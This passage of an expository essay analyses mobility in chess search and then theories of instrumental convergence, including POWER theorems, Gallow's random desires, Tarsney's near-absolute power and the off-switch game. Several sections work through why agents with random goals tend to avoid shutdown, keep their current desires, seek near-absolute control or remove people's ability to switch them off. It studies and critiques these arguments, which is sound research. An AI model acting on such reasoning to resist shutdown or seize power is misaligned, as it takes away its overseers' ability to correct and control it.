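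Extra choices matter most to whoever moves last before the scoring. In a search of odd depth, White moves last and benefits from an open position, while in a search of even depth, Black does. Random scores therefore create no stable preference for positions that give both players more choices. At every depth, the theorem guarantees a preference for gaining choices when the opponent gains none, or for leaving the opponent fewer choices without having fewer oneself.

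### What the theorem leaves to the game

The domination theorem predicts which moves the program will pick, but whether those moves are good depends on the game. Levene and Fenner explicitly assume that a move is better the more it restricts the opponent's choices and the less it restricts the mover's later ones. They consider this mobility assumption reasonable for chess, Othello and many similar games, but they do not prove it for any of them. The theorem would also hold in a game won by the first player without a legal move, and there the program's preference for mobility would be a handicap.

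Levene and Fenner need further assumptions to show that deeper search improves play. A move that dominates another within four plies may no longer do so within six, for example if it confines the opponent briefly and then frees all their pieces. They therefore assume that every move is either good or bad and that, as the search deepens, good moves give White much more choice than bad ones do, and Black much less. If so, and if there are enough possible scores, a random-score program that searches at least two plies deeper than another wins more than half of their decisive games.

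This proof assumes that good moves are the ones that lead to mobility, so it is not independent evidence that mobility wins games. The evidence for chess comes from Beal and Smith's matches. Random numbers contain no information about a position, so the random-scoring program could beat the all-zero player only by responding to the shape of the game tree, meaning how many moves each side has at each turn. Its wins therefore show that the shape of the tree carries information about who is likely to win.

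Like the matches between versions of Phoenix, however, these matches cannot separate the benefit of having more moves from that of having more space.

### Games in which deeper search does not help

Theorists have found models in which searching deeper makes decisions worse, contrary to what most programmers had assumed. They call this pathology. Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, demonstrated it in a game devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The players start with a square board on which every cell holds a random 1 or 0. One player cuts the board in half vertically and discards one half, then the other cuts what is left horizontally and does the same. They alternate until one cell remains. If it holds a 1, whoever moved last wins.

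A natural way to evaluate a position is to count the 1s that are left, and this count becomes much more accurate towards the end of the game. Nau calculated how often a program using the count would choose correctly when one move wins and the other loses. With seven or fewer moves to go, deeper search tended to help. As games got longer than that, deeper search made the choice worse more often, unless the search came close to the end of the game.

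The evaluation in Pearl's game contains real information, so this failure is different from the one random scores would produce. Random scores would be useless there because every position offers exactly two moves. Mobility therefore never varies, and a program using random scores would play at random at any search depth short of the end of the game.

In *The Nature of Minimax Search*, Beal (1999) recalls that early models, including his own, predicted that search would make evaluations less reliable. This effect, called pathology, puzzled researchers because search worked so well in practice. Minimax acts on the most extreme scores, which are often the mistaken ones. If a program has an independent 2% chance of misjudging each position, it has a 45% chance of misjudging at least one of 30 replies.

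Beal's solution was to add clustering to the model. In real games, positions reached from the same parent tend to have the same true value. A won position therefore usually has several winning moves, and the program has to misjudge all of them to miss the win. With this change, the model predicts that search helps, and helps more the deeper it goes.

Levene and Fenner discuss a related result by Schrüfer for trees with the same number of moves, b, in every position. In these trees, errors shrink with depth if the probability of having exactly one winning move is below 1/b, which is about 3% for 30 moves. As in the imagined match with the referee, having several good moves protects a player.

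The Beal effect may not hold in Go. Beal expected random scores to work in nearly all games that people like to play, but noted that in Go the number of moves is roughly the number of empty points. That number falls steadily and is almost the same for both players, so it is a poor guide to who is ahead. He thought the effect might return if the program also counted captured stones, but he had not tried it.

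### Regular trees and independent scores

The domination theorem assumes that, after a given move, all positions at the same depth have the same number of legal moves. Levene and Fenner call this property level-regularity and regard it as a reasonable approximation, obtained by averaging over the positions at each depth. But chess is often far from level-regular, since a check may leave three legal replies where a quiet move leaves thirty.

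The mover's average number of choices can also mislead, because the opponent chooses which position to enter. Suppose two moves each allow two replies. After the first move, either reply leaves the mover three choices. After the second, one reply leaves one choice and the other leaves five. Both moves give the mover three choices on average. But the opponent can often use the reply that leaves only one, so a program with continuous random scores picks the second move only 32% of the time.

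The other simplification is that the scores are independent. In *AlphaBeta is not as good as you think*, Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2025) criticise a long tradition of testing search algorithms on trees with independent final values. If there are only finitely many possible values, the value at the top of a deep tree is almost always the same, so the algorithms only confirm a known answer. For example, if there are two moves at every turn and more than about 38% of final positions are wins for the player who moves last, Nau's formula implies that this player almost certainly has a forced win in a deep tree. In real games, a winning position tends to have many wins below it, but trees with independent values lack this pattern.

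Boige and colleagues instead build trees from the top down. They draw a value for the starting position, let one of the next positions inherit it, and draw values for the others that are consistent with it under minimax. They repeat this at every level. Positions with the same parent therefore have related values, and the resulting games can be much harder for the algorithms to solve.

This criticism applies to anyone who treats independent scores as a model of what positions are worth, or of what an agent might want. It does not affect the explanation of what Beal and Smith's program did, because that program used random numbers as scores, which made them independent by design. Repeated positions are an exception if the program keeps one score for each, because two routes to the same position then give only one chance of a high score.

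For an agent with a recognisable goal, similar outcomes usually have similar values, so a new option that closely resembles an old one adds little. In the two-ply example, if the 30 replies fall into three groups of ten and all replies in a group have the same score, they count as only three independent replies. White then picks the move that leaves 10 independent replies only 3/13 of the time, or 23%, down from 75%, even though the move counts are still 10 and 30.

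### Random scores as random goals

Each set of random scores ranks the final positions without regard to chess, so it can stand for an arbitrary goal. The same preference for a lead in mobility appears on average across all such rankings. This is a small but real example of a means that serves many ends, and the best reason to think the chess results have some bearing on instrumental convergence.

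However, the program keeps each of these goals for only one move and never carries one out, because Crafty's random evaluation function draws a new number each time the search calls it. An agent that kept a single random goal would move to its highest-scoring position once that came within reach. It would do so even if the position had hardly any moves, provided that its goal gave no weight to anything afterwards.

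A larger difference is that minimax gives the opponent exactly the opposite of the player's goals. If White's random scores happen to favour a position with a knight on a1, minimax treats Black as trying above all to prevent it. This is harmless in chess, because the players do want opposite results. But someone who reads the scores as random goals for an AI system would have to assume that the people around the system always want the opposite of what it wants.

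The two-ply result depends on the assumption that the opponent chooses the reply with the lowest score for White. Against such an opponent, White has a 0.75 probability of picking the move that leaves 10 replies over the one that leaves 30. If the second player shared White's goal and chose the highest score, the probability would be 0.25, because White would want its partner to have as many choices as possible. If the second player moved at random, White would compare the average score after each move, and the probability would be 0.5.

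The preference for having more choices later depends less on what the other player wants. If the second player has only one possible reply, that player's goals make no difference, and White still prefers 30 later choices to 10 with probability 0.75. An agent acting alone with random goals would show the same preference. The tendency to restrict others, which is more worrying in an AI system, comes from the assumption in the random-score experiments that the other player wants the opposite.

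## One goal in a game, many goals in the world

A chess player may want more moves because they cannot foresee the opponent's replies, or because they cannot calculate which of their own moves is best. They don't want more moves in case their goal changes, since they want to win throughout the game. Instrumental convergence is a claim about agents with different goals, so evidence from players who all want to win supports it only if their reasons for wanting options also apply to agents with other goals.

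### Three reasons to want options

An agent may want options because it doesn't know how others will reply or can't calculate far enough ahead. It may also want them because it doesn't know what its future goals will be, and so can't tell which options it will need.

Players of ordinary games have reason to keep their options open only because they don't know how their opponents will reply and can't calculate every possibility. A chess player who knew every reply in advance and could calculate to the end of the game would lose nothing by giving up every move except the best one. But a student who hasn't chosen a career would have a reason to keep up several subjects even if she could predict all her exam results, because she doesn't yet know which subjects she will need.

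A reader asked Edouard Harris, who had helped extend POWER to situations with several agents, how his measure would apply to chess. The reader noted that pieces in the centre seem to give a player power, but only as the ability to answer whatever the opponent does in order to win. Harris conceded that his measure was not very useful for such a case. It assumes that an AI learns far faster than the human it interacts with, so it could only represent chess as a person playing a superintelligent machine. He suspected that if one player moved at random and the other had varied goals about which pieces were left, the positions with high POWER would be those with high mobility. But that setup would change both the opponent and the goal, so the result would be evidence about a game other than chess.

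The student's case also differs from Bostrom's thesis because she is uncertain about her own goals. In Bostrom's thesis, an observer is uncertain about the agents' goals, but each agent may know exactly what it wants.

### Random goals without an opponent

Suppose an agent acting alone must choose between two branches. One leads to n final outcomes and the other to m, and once in a branch the agent can reach any outcome there. It cares only about the final outcome, and the outcomes' values are independent random numbers from the same continuous distribution. Each of the n + m outcomes is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, so the agent takes the first branch with probability

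n/(n + m).

If shutdown is one outcome and staying switched on leads to 99 others, 99% of such agents avoid shutdown. Unlike the domination theorem for random-score search, this result holds without an opponent.

*Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems*, a forum post, lists the conditions for results of this kind. The agent must act optimally and care about the distant future as much as the near future, its environment must be finite and deterministic, and rewards must be independent and identically distributed. Without the long horizon, the advantage of keeping options open can disappear. An agent that cares only about its next state compares just the first states of two branches, and is equally likely to prefer either one.

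The agent in this calculation knows its favourite outcome and heads straight for it, so it has no use for the other outcomes in the branch. An agent that sought its least favourite outcome would also choose the first branch with probability n/(n + m), because each outcome is equally likely to be the worst. Turner and Tadepalli prove that such tendencies hold for these "anti-optimal" agents and for agents that settle for any outcome above some threshold. The formula holds because a target chosen at random is more likely to lie in the larger branch, whether or not options are useful to the agent.

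### Turner and colleagues' theorem

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a more general result that does not require independent rewards. An agent moves among a finite number of states and receives a reward R(s) whenever it is in state s. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks each reward by a factor of γ for every step of delay. Each policy π produces a list that records how often the agent visits each state, with later visits counting for less:

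f(π, s) = Σₜ γᵗ e(sₜ).

Here e(sₜ) is a list with a 1 for the state visited at time t and a 0 for every other state. To find the value of a policy, one multiplies each entry by that state's reward and adds up the results. F(s) is the set of all the lists that the agent can produce starting from s, so it represents the agent's options there. POWER is then

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)],

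where V* is the value of the best policy for a given reward function and E averages over reward functions. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

F(s) contains a copy of F(s′) if swapping the names of some pairs of states turns every list in F(s′) into one that is also in F(s). The theorem says that if it does, then for every discount rate

POWER(s, γ) ≥ₘₒₛₜ POWER(s′, γ).

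The subscript refers to a comparison across all versions of a probability distribution over reward functions that differ only in which states get which rewards. For any starting distribution, at least as many of these versions give s more POWER than s′ as give it less. A companion result establishes the same relation for how often each of two actions is optimal, provided that the agent can reach the states beyond them only by taking one of those actions.

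Suppose a machine can either shut down or enter a room with two places, a and b, and stay forever in whichever it picks. Its goal depends only on where it ends up, and gives the three endings the values 3, 2 and 1 in some order. Shutdown is best in two of the six orders and the room in the other four. The proof works by swapping values. If shutdown is best, swapping its value with that of a makes the room best, and swapping its value with that of b gives a second order that favours the room. Every order that favours shutdown therefore has two counterparts that favour the room. The same holds for any three different values.

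The paper's example has two rooms, each with two connected states. The agent can stay in either state of the right-hand room, but in only one state of the left-hand room. If rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the agent is very patient, POWER is 1/2 after shutdown, 7/12 in the left-hand room (measured from the state where the agent can stay), and 2/3 in the right-hand room.

Turner and colleagues also apply their results to the video game Pac-Man, in a position where a ghost will kill any player that goes left. They keep the maze and the ghosts but replace the usual score with other reward functions. Death leads to a single final state, while the other directions lead to thousands of patterns the player could repeat indefinitely. So for most reward functions, a player that maximises its long-run average reward doesn't go left. Varying the goal this way is easier for Pac-Man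 than for chess because the ghosts' behaviour is part of the rules, whereas anyone who changes White's goal in chess must also decide what Black now wants.

### From most goals to likely goals

Thorstad objects that permutations of an agent's values are poor evidence of what the agent will do, or even of what it could easily have done. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone with those two values swapped would rob her, but a slightly different upbringing would not have turned Thorstad into that person. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 raises the share of permutations that favour a crime from a half to three quarters, but it doesn't make Thorstad any more likely to commit one.

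Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They compare their definition of "most" to a vote in which each permutation counts equally, and they note that some permutations may be more likely than others in practice. They also note that AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though they think it may be hard to find one that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking. Alexander Turner went further in a May 2023 note added to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a forum post about this work. He called the post's narrow technical claims correct but "practically irrelevant to alignment". He now thinks the post gives a badly unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in training. A reward function changes a system's behaviour during training, but the trained system need not have that reward as its goal.

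The theorem describes an environment, and it predicts behaviour only when combined with an account of how agents in that environment get their goals. Without such an account, counting permutations is a reasonable starting point, but developers have some information about how training shapes a system, and they should use it.

### Options that a well-informed agent ignores

Turner and colleagues give an example in which agents with random goals usually don't move towards higher POWER, though one might expect them to almost by definition. The following map has the same numbers as their example. A traveller can either go north to a town or take a road that bypasses the town and leads directly to a junction. From the town, the traveller can settle there or continue to the junction, where one road leads to a farm and another to a harbour. Each place's value is drawn independently and uniformly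 from between 0 and 1. The traveller is very patient but would still rather arrive sooner.

The town gives access to three places to settle, so its POWER is 3/4, the average value of the best of three. The junction gives access to two, so its POWER is 2/3. But a traveller who knows all the values goes north only if the town is the best of the three, which happens a third of the time. Otherwise the best place is the farm or the harbour, and the direct road gets there a step sooner. Two thirds of travellers therefore choose the road with fewer options.

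Programs that play chess with random scores resemble these travellers in one respect. They lean towards mobile positions without valuing a later change of goal, because their scores are fixed within a single search.

### Chess with other goals

Xu's reversed variant, in which each player tries to be checkmated, keeps the moves of chess but changes the goal. His explanation of why it resembles ordinary chess at first is plausible. An opponent who doesn't want to give checkmate will do so only when no other legal move is left, and a player needs a dominant position to force that. But this is only one additional goal, and it is closely related to the original because both require taking away nearly all of the opponent's alternatives. A goal such as getting a knight to a particular square might need much less control, especially if the opponent didn't care where the knight went. Xu was describing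 a general impression and gave no move counts.

People often use the name suicide chess for another game, better known as losing chess, in which a player wins by losing all their pieces. Captures are compulsory and the king is an ordinary piece. Because the rules change along with the goal, comparing this game with ordinary chess cannot isolate the effect of the goal. Compulsory captures also change the value of mobility, because an opponent can reduce a player's legal moves from thirty to one by offering a piece.

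In a third example, a programmer altered Stockfish so that, as far as he remembered, its evaluation function rewarded only the king's progress up the board. He wanted to create joke games in support of an opening that brings the king out on the second move. When the program searched only a few moves ahead, it advanced the king immediately. When it searched deeply, it mostly attacked the other side first and advanced the king late in the game, which spoiled the joke. He said it did this because the attack made it safer for the king to move.

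The altered program still scored checkmate as infinitely good, and a deeper search finds more checkmates, so the program may have attacked in order to give mate. This makes the result weaker evidence than it seems that a program will find the usual means to an unusual end. A program that scored only its king's progress should have avoided giving mate until the king reached the far side, because mate ends the game. The programmer was also recalling work from eight years earlier. He shared the code and put a version online for people to play against, but he gave one sample game and no statistics.

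A proper test would remove the bonus for checkmate and draw several hundred goals at random, such as having a rook on a certain square at move 60. Researchers would then count each program's legal moves at move 20 and compare the counts with those of programs that have no goal. They would also need to test separately against opponents that try to prevent the goal and opponents that ignore it, since a program might seek mobility only against resistance. Neither Xu nor the programmer reported anything like this, so their evidence about chess with varied goals is anecdotal.

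### What random desires predict

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asks what we could predict about a superintelligent agent, Sia, if her desires were a random sample from all possible desires. He assumes that our estimate of how much she likes a world is the same for every possible world, that she is as likely to like a world more than we estimate by a given amount as less by the same amount, and that how much she likes one world is independent of how much she likes another. Each possible world includes what Sia does to bring it about, so a world in which she seizes computers and then calculates the digits of π differs from one in which she only calculates them, and she may care about the difference.

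With worlds described this finely, no two acts lead to the same world, so one act's possible outcomes never include another's. That kind of inclusion made the knight on d4 at least as good as the cornered knight. Gallow proves that Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts in a one-off decision. The same is true of any two complete plans if she commits to one at the start of a series of decisions.

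This compares single plans, while the n/(n + m) result compares whole branches, so the two are consistent. Suppose Sia can take one of ten prizes, which appear on successive days, and taking one ends the game. For any two prizes, she is equally likely to prefer either one. But nine of the ten plans begin with waiting, so if each plan is equally likely to be her favourite, she waits today with probability 9/10.

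Gallow therefore accepts that Sia is biased towards choices that allow more choices later. He also finds that she is biased towards leaving less to chance. Suppose her desires are normally distributed and she must choose among a certain outcome, a gamble between two equally likely outcomes, and a gamble among four equally likely outcomes. She chooses the certain outcome 38% of the time, the two-way gamble 33% and the four-way gamble 29%. A gamble averages good outcomes with bad ones, so it is less likely than a certain outcome to be either the best option or the worst.

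These two biases can conflict. If one branch offers two certain outcomes and another offers three, Sia takes the branch with two 40% of the time. But if each of the three plans in the larger branch could lead to any of a thousand equally likely outcomes, she takes the branch with two about 74% of the time. In an online discussion of a draft of the paper, Gallow said he had no idea which bias would be stronger in any particular decision. Counting legal moves cannot show which is stronger either, because the count does not measure how predictable the results of each move are.

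Sia's third bias is towards keeping her current desires. Suppose she can either keep them and choose between a and b, or adopt new desires that will make her choose a. She compares the world in which she changes and gets a with the better of the two worlds in which she doesn't change. If the values of these three worlds are independent and identically distributed, she keeps her desires two thirds of the time. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward and Jen Semler, disputes the broader claim that instrumental rationality requires agents to preserve their goals.

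Gallow warns against equating a bias towards having more choices later with a bias towards survival. He imagines that Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Most of her plans involve playing at least once, so she is more likely to play than to take the safe option. The example depends on the safe option ending the game. Outside such games, staying alive usually brings further decisions, so the two biases will often favour the same option, but Gallow's point is that this depends on the situation.

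### Near-absolute power

Tarsney showed that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict the choices of agents whose goals are unknown. But he points to an important exception, absolute power, which is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. In his earlier example, agents ranked two four-outcome situations differently depending on whether they dreaded one outcome or wanted only one. With absolute power, an agent that dreads one outcome could avoid it and an agent that wants only one could secure it, so both would have an expected utility of 1, the highest possible.

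No real agent will have absolute power, but the exception doesn't require it. A small change in the probabilities an agent can bring about makes only a small change in its expected utility, so near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney adds that agents may accept large sacrifices or risks to get it if their alternatives are poor. For example, if an agent's favourite outcome is worth 10/11 (the average value of the best of ten outcomes with independent uniform values between 0 and 1) and its alternative is worth 0.5, it would accept up to a 45% risk of getting nothing in exchange for a chance at complete control. If its alternative is worth 0.9, it would accept only a 1% risk.

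How much this exception matters depends on the world that AI agents enter. If some of them have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, we can predict something about their behaviour while knowing almost nothing about their goals. If they enter a world of many competing powers, where even the strongest cannot hope for such control and seeking power is risky, Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may be of little use in predicting what they will do.

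This also suggests a narrower reading of Xu's example. A player with a queen and two rooks against a bare king has almost complete control over the result, and may be able to force either a win or, in the reversed game, their own checkmate. That position serves opposite goals, but a lead of 40 moves to 32, the size of lead that Slater found to be associated with winning, may not.

### Agents that do not know their own goal

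The economist David Kreps gave a mathematical account of the preference for flexibility in 1979. He considered someone who chooses a menu now and an item from it later. Suppose they never think a menu gets worse when it gets longer. Suppose also that, if adding certain items to a menu brings no benefit, adding them to a longer version of that menu brings none either. Kreps proved that such a person chooses as if they had a list of possible future tastes and valued each menu M by

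V(M) = Σₛ max u(x, s), with the maximum taken over the items x in M.

Here u(x, s) is the value of item x if their taste turns out to be s, weighted by the importance of that possibility. Suppose a diner has a 60% chance of wanting fish and a 40% chance of wanting meat, and values the dish they want at 1 and the other at 0. A menu with only fish is worth 0.6 to them, and a menu with both is worth 1. If they already knew they would want fish, both menus would be worth 1.

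POWER has almost the same form as Kreps's formula, since both take the best available result for each goal and combine these results across goals. But in Kreps's formula the goals are one person's possible future tastes, so that person has a reason to maximise the total. In POWER, the goals may belong to many different agents, and an agent that knows its own goal has no reason to care about the average.

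On the map with the town and the junction, the travellers' choice depends on when they learn the value of each place. If they know the values before setting out, only a third of them go north. If they will learn the values only after their first step, and until then have no reason to favour any place, all of them go north, because they expect a value of 3/4 there and 2/3 at the junction. The roads and the range of possible goals are the same in both cases. Chess has no equivalent of the second case, because the players know from the start what counts as winning.

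AI systems could also face many possible goals, if their designers intend it. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) describes a two-player game in which a human tells an AI its objective only after the AI has begun to act. The AI does best by maximising its expected performance over the objectives it considers plausible. For instance, if it might later learn that the human cares about a vase, it has a reason not to break the vase now.

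Turner also tested a method that rewards an agent for completing its task but penalises it for changing its ability to achieve a range of other goals. In small grid worlds, this made agents cautious about irreversible changes, even when the other goals were random. Because the penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses, it can discourage an agent from seeking power, so an agent can preserve its options without trying to accumulate more.

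Uncertainty about its own goal can give an agent a reason to leave a choice to someone else. *The Off-Switch Game* (Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) analyses a case of this kind. Suppose a robot is supposed to do what a person wants, and is considering an action that has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to that person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting immediately has an expected value of 2, and switching itself off has a value of 0. If the robot first lets the person decide whether to switch it off, and the person knows what they want, it acts only in the good case and the expected value is 6.

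The robot does best here by keeping the person's options open and giving up control over its own. This depends on the person's judgement and on the robot being uncertain about something the person knows. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability q in either case, waiting is worth 6 − 10q, which beats acting immediately only if q is below 40%. A robot that is sure the action is worth 10 has no reason to wait, and one that expects to find the answer itself has a reason to keep control until it does.

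## Opposed payoffs and the cases where extra options hurt

A player can ignore a move they don't want to make, but they can't stop other players from reacting to the fact that they have it. In a zero-sum game between good players, those reactions never leave the player worse off for having the extra move, but in a general-sum game they can, so it is sometimes worth giving something up to have fewer options.

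### Added moves in a zero-sum game

A player's guaranteed value is the highest average payoff they can secure whatever the opponent does. Suppose a player picks move i with probability xᵢ, and aᵢⱼ is the player's payoff from move i against the opponent's reply j. The guaranteed value is

v = maxₓ minⱼ Σᵢ xᵢaᵢⱼ.

If the player gains a move, they can still use any old mixture by giving the new move a probability of zero, and that mixture secures as much as before, so v cannot fall. If the opponent gains a reply, it can lower what a mixture secures but cannot raise it, so v cannot rise. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (Leonardos and Melolidakis, 2016) includes both facts in a lemma. The argument also works for chess, where players take turns. An extra move for White cannot lower the maximum at that position, and an extra move for Black cannot raise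 the minimum. Working back to the current position by minimax never reverses the direction of such a change.

In the earlier minimax example, White had one move worth −2 after Black's best reply and another worth 0, so White could secure 0. A third move worth +1 would raise this to +1, and a third move worth −5 would leave it at 0. If Black instead gained a reply that reduced the second move's value to −3, White could secure only −2.

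The lemma also holds in general-sum games. In a zero-sum game, two good players receive exactly their guaranteed values, because any gain for one is a loss for the other. In many general-sum games, however, a player receives more than the guaranteed value, and an extra option can reduce that surplus.

The proof compares a game with the same game plus one available move, but two chess positions almost never differ in only that way. A move that frees White's bishop also changes where Black's pieces can go and where White's other moves lead, so a position with 40 moves is not the position with 32 moves plus eight more. The proof therefore gives no reason to prefer the position with more moves. It does extend the point about the knight on d4, by showing that keeping every old possibility and gaining new ones is harmless even against an opponent who reacts.

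### Zugzwang and stalemate

Chess players call a position zugzwang if every legal move worsens the position of the player who has to move. Suppose White has a king on d6 and a pawn on c7, and Black has only a king on c8. White has six legal moves and Black has one. If it is Black's turn, Black's king must go to b7, White's king goes to d7, and the pawn becomes a queen. If it is White's turn, the game is a draw, because one of the six moves stalemates Black and the other five abandon the pawn. The move counts are the same whoever's turn it is, so mobility cannot distinguish the win from the draw.

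Zugzwang hurts a player because they can't pass, not because they have moves available. White would win if allowed to pass, and Black would draw if allowed to pass once.

Because of stalemate, having one legal move can be worse for a player than having none. If we move White's king to c6, add a white pawn on a2 and a black pawn on a3, and make it Black's turn, Black has no legal moves and the game is a draw. If the black pawn is on a4 instead, Black has one legal move, to a3. White's king then returns to d6, and White wins as before. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the legal move replaces the draw by stalemate rather than adding to Black's options.

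Such positions are uncommon enough in chess that programmers can assume they won't occur. *Verified Null-Move Pruning* (2008) describes a shortcut that assumes passing is never the best choice. The program lets one side pass and searches the resulting position less deeply than usual. If passing already looks good enough, the program skips the real moves, since the best of them should be better still. The shortcut fails badly in zugzwang, so programs avoid it in endgames where zugzwang is likely. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, zugzwang matters more in Othello, where programs either do without the shortcut or use it differently.

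An Othello player who runs out of safe moves must make a damaging one, so spare moves are valuable partly because the rules forbid waiting. This limits how far Othello results apply elsewhere, since a company that dislikes all its available projects, for example, can usually decline them all.

### An incumbent that can only fight

Suppose a firm, the incumbent, has a market to itself and earns 3. A rival can stay out and earn 0, or enter. The incumbent's only response to entry is a price war, which leaves the incumbent with 0 and the rival with −1. The rival therefore stays out, and the incumbent keeps its 3.

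The incumbent now gets an extra option, accommodating the rival, which earns each firm 1. Once the rival has entered, the incumbent prefers this to fighting, which earns it 0. The rival foresees this and enters, so the incumbent earns 1 instead of 3. The incumbent could announce that it will fight anyway, but the rival has no reason to believe it.

The incumbent's guaranteed value has risen, as the lemma requires. Before, the worst outcome was entry followed by a price war, worth 0, and now the incumbent can always get at least 1. If the rival cared only about harming the incumbent, it would enter in both cases, and the extra option would raise the incumbent's earnings from 0 to 1. The option hurts the incumbent because the rival pursues its own profit and would rather stay out than fight.

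The example also limits what follows from Tarsney's result that a randomly chosen agent favours a situation offering every old lottery plus some new ones. In Tarsney's decision trees, everything outside the agent's control is a chance event with a fixed probability. A rival who reacts to the agent's options changes those probabilities. Once the incumbent can accommodate, none of its strategies keeps the rival out, so it no longer has every old lottery. The theorem remains true, but adding an option no longer guarantees that its condition holds.

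Leonardos and Melolidakis suggest a second example, based on a game called the Traveler's Dilemma. Two players each name a whole number from 2 to 100. Both receive the lower number, but if the numbers differ, whoever named the lower one gets 2 extra and the other loses 2. Suppose the first player can only say 100. The second does best by saying 99, and the first receives 97. If the first player can also say 99, the second drops to 98 and the first receives 96. When both players can say any number in the range, the only Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone) is for both to say 2. The extra options have reduced the first player's payoff from 97 to 2, even though nobody forced the player to use them. People who play the game in experiments tend to name much higher numbers, so the equilibrium exaggerates the harm from having more options.

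### Binding oneself

The economist Thomas Schelling based a theory of bargaining on this effect. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), he argued that the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself. One of his examples is a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, so he won't do it. If the seller knows this and would rather sell at $16,000 than not at all, the buyer gets his price.

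Schelling describes a commitment as a visible and irreversible cut in some of one's own payoffs (*The Strategy of Conflict*, 1980; first published in 1960). In the game below, Column chooses first and Row then replies. Each cell lists Row's payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 5 | 1, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 1 | 5, 2 |

If Column chooses Left, Row will choose Top and Column will get 5. If Column chooses Right, Row will choose Bottom and Column will get 2. Column therefore chooses Left, and Row gets 2. But suppose Row first arranges to incur a penalty of 5 for choosing Top. Row's payoffs there fall to −3 and −4, so Row will choose Bottom whatever Column does. Column now does better with Right, and Row gets 5. Row gains 3 even though the penalty made two of the four outcomes worse for Row and none better.

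The game of Chicken is a more dangerous version. Two drivers head towards each other, and whoever swerves loses face. Suppose a driver gets 1 if only the other swerves, −1 if only they swerve, 0 if both do and −10 in a crash. An article in the New Statesman mentions the tactic of throwing the steering wheel out of the window. The other driver can then choose only between −1 and −10, so they swerve, and the driver without a wheel gets 1, the best possible result. But throwing away the wheel lowers that driver's guaranteed value from −1 to −10.

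The tactic works only if the other side sees the commitment, believes it and can still respond. Otherwise, according to Schelling, it is a needless surrender of flexibility. Both sides can also lose if both commit. A house seller who has also made a binding promise to accept no less than $19,000 cannot sell to the buyer with the bet, although both would gain from a price between their limits. Similarly, two drivers who both throw away their steering wheels will crash.

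People can also benefit when someone else removes their options. A voter who can prove how they voted is open to threats and bribes. A secret ballot removes that ability, which makes a threat useless. A severe penalty for paying blackmail can protect a potential victim in the same way.

None of this can happen in a zero-sum game between good players. As Schelling notes, moving first is never an advantage in such a game if both players are rational and fully informed. A chess player who promised to castle next move, whatever the opponent did, could gain nothing against good play and might lose by it. A search of master games for cases where options hurt would therefore find none that work like the entry game, however many games it covered, and their absence from chess is not evidence that they are rare elsewhere.

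### Denying options to others

A player's lead in mobility is the number of moves they have minus the number their opponent has, so it grows as much when the opponent loses a move as when the player gains one. This is reasonable in a zero-sum game, where whatever Black loses, White gains, so White benefits from restricting Black's choices.

In other settings, reducing another party's options does not necessarily improve one's own position. If a bakery stopped its miller from grinding fine flour, the miller would have one option fewer and the bakery would have worse bread. Even where interests conflict, it matters which options the other side has. An AI system with an unfinished goal might gain by removing people's ability to switch it off, but it might also depend on those people to repair its hardware and supply its electricity, so counting the options they had left would not show whether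 it had gained.

We should therefore be careful about treating game results as evidence that agents will keep their own options open. Slater combined both players' move counts into one number, so his slope doesn't show how much of the benefit came from having moves and how much from denying them to the opponent. In the random-score experiments, a two-ply search favours only limiting the opponent's moves. Estimating the effect of each side's moves separately would help, but the value of denial would still come from games in which the players want opposite outcomes.

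### POWER in a constant-sum game

In 2021, Jacob Stavrianos extended POWER to games with several players, under Turner's mentorship. Stavrianos, in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, starts from a fixed description, σ, of how everyone plays. A player's POWER is the best expected payoff they could get by changing only their own play, averaged over the goals they might have:

POWERᵢ(σ) = E[maxₐ uᵢ(a, σ₋ᵢ)].

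Here uᵢ(a, σ₋ᵢ) is player i's expected payoff from action a, given their goal and how the others play. The theorem covers constant-sum games, in which the payoffs always add up to some number c. In these games

Σᵢ POWERᵢ(σ) ≥ c,

with equality exactly when σ is a Nash equilibrium. The proof is short. What each player could get is at least what they actually get, and what they actually get adds up to c. The two totals are equal only if nobody could do better by changing their own play.

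Stavrianos illustrates this with two chess beginners. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and a draw counts as a win for Black, so the payoffs always add up to 0. Each beginner plays so badly that the best strategy against them would easily win. Each therefore has a POWER of about 1, and the total is about 2, although they can't both win. Every mistake counts twice because the player who made it could have avoided it and the opponent could have exploited it.

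Suppose the players are a little better, so that White can win 90% of the time with the best reply to Black's habits, and Black can win 70% of the time with the best reply to White's. White's POWER is then 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and Black's is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, for a total of 1.2. If Black then learns a defence that cuts White's best chance of winning to 60%, White's POWER falls to 0.2. Black's stays at 0.4 because it depends only on how White plays.

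Stavrianos infers that POWER becomes scarcer as agents get smarter and take the opportunities open to them. This is true if they end up at an equilibrium, but an improvement along the way can raise the total. Suppose that in rock, paper, scissors, one player always chooses scissors and the other chooses at random. The random player has a POWER of 1, because rock would always win, and the scissors player has 0. If the random player switches to rock, their results improve, but the scissors player could now win every time with paper, so the total rises from 1 to 2.

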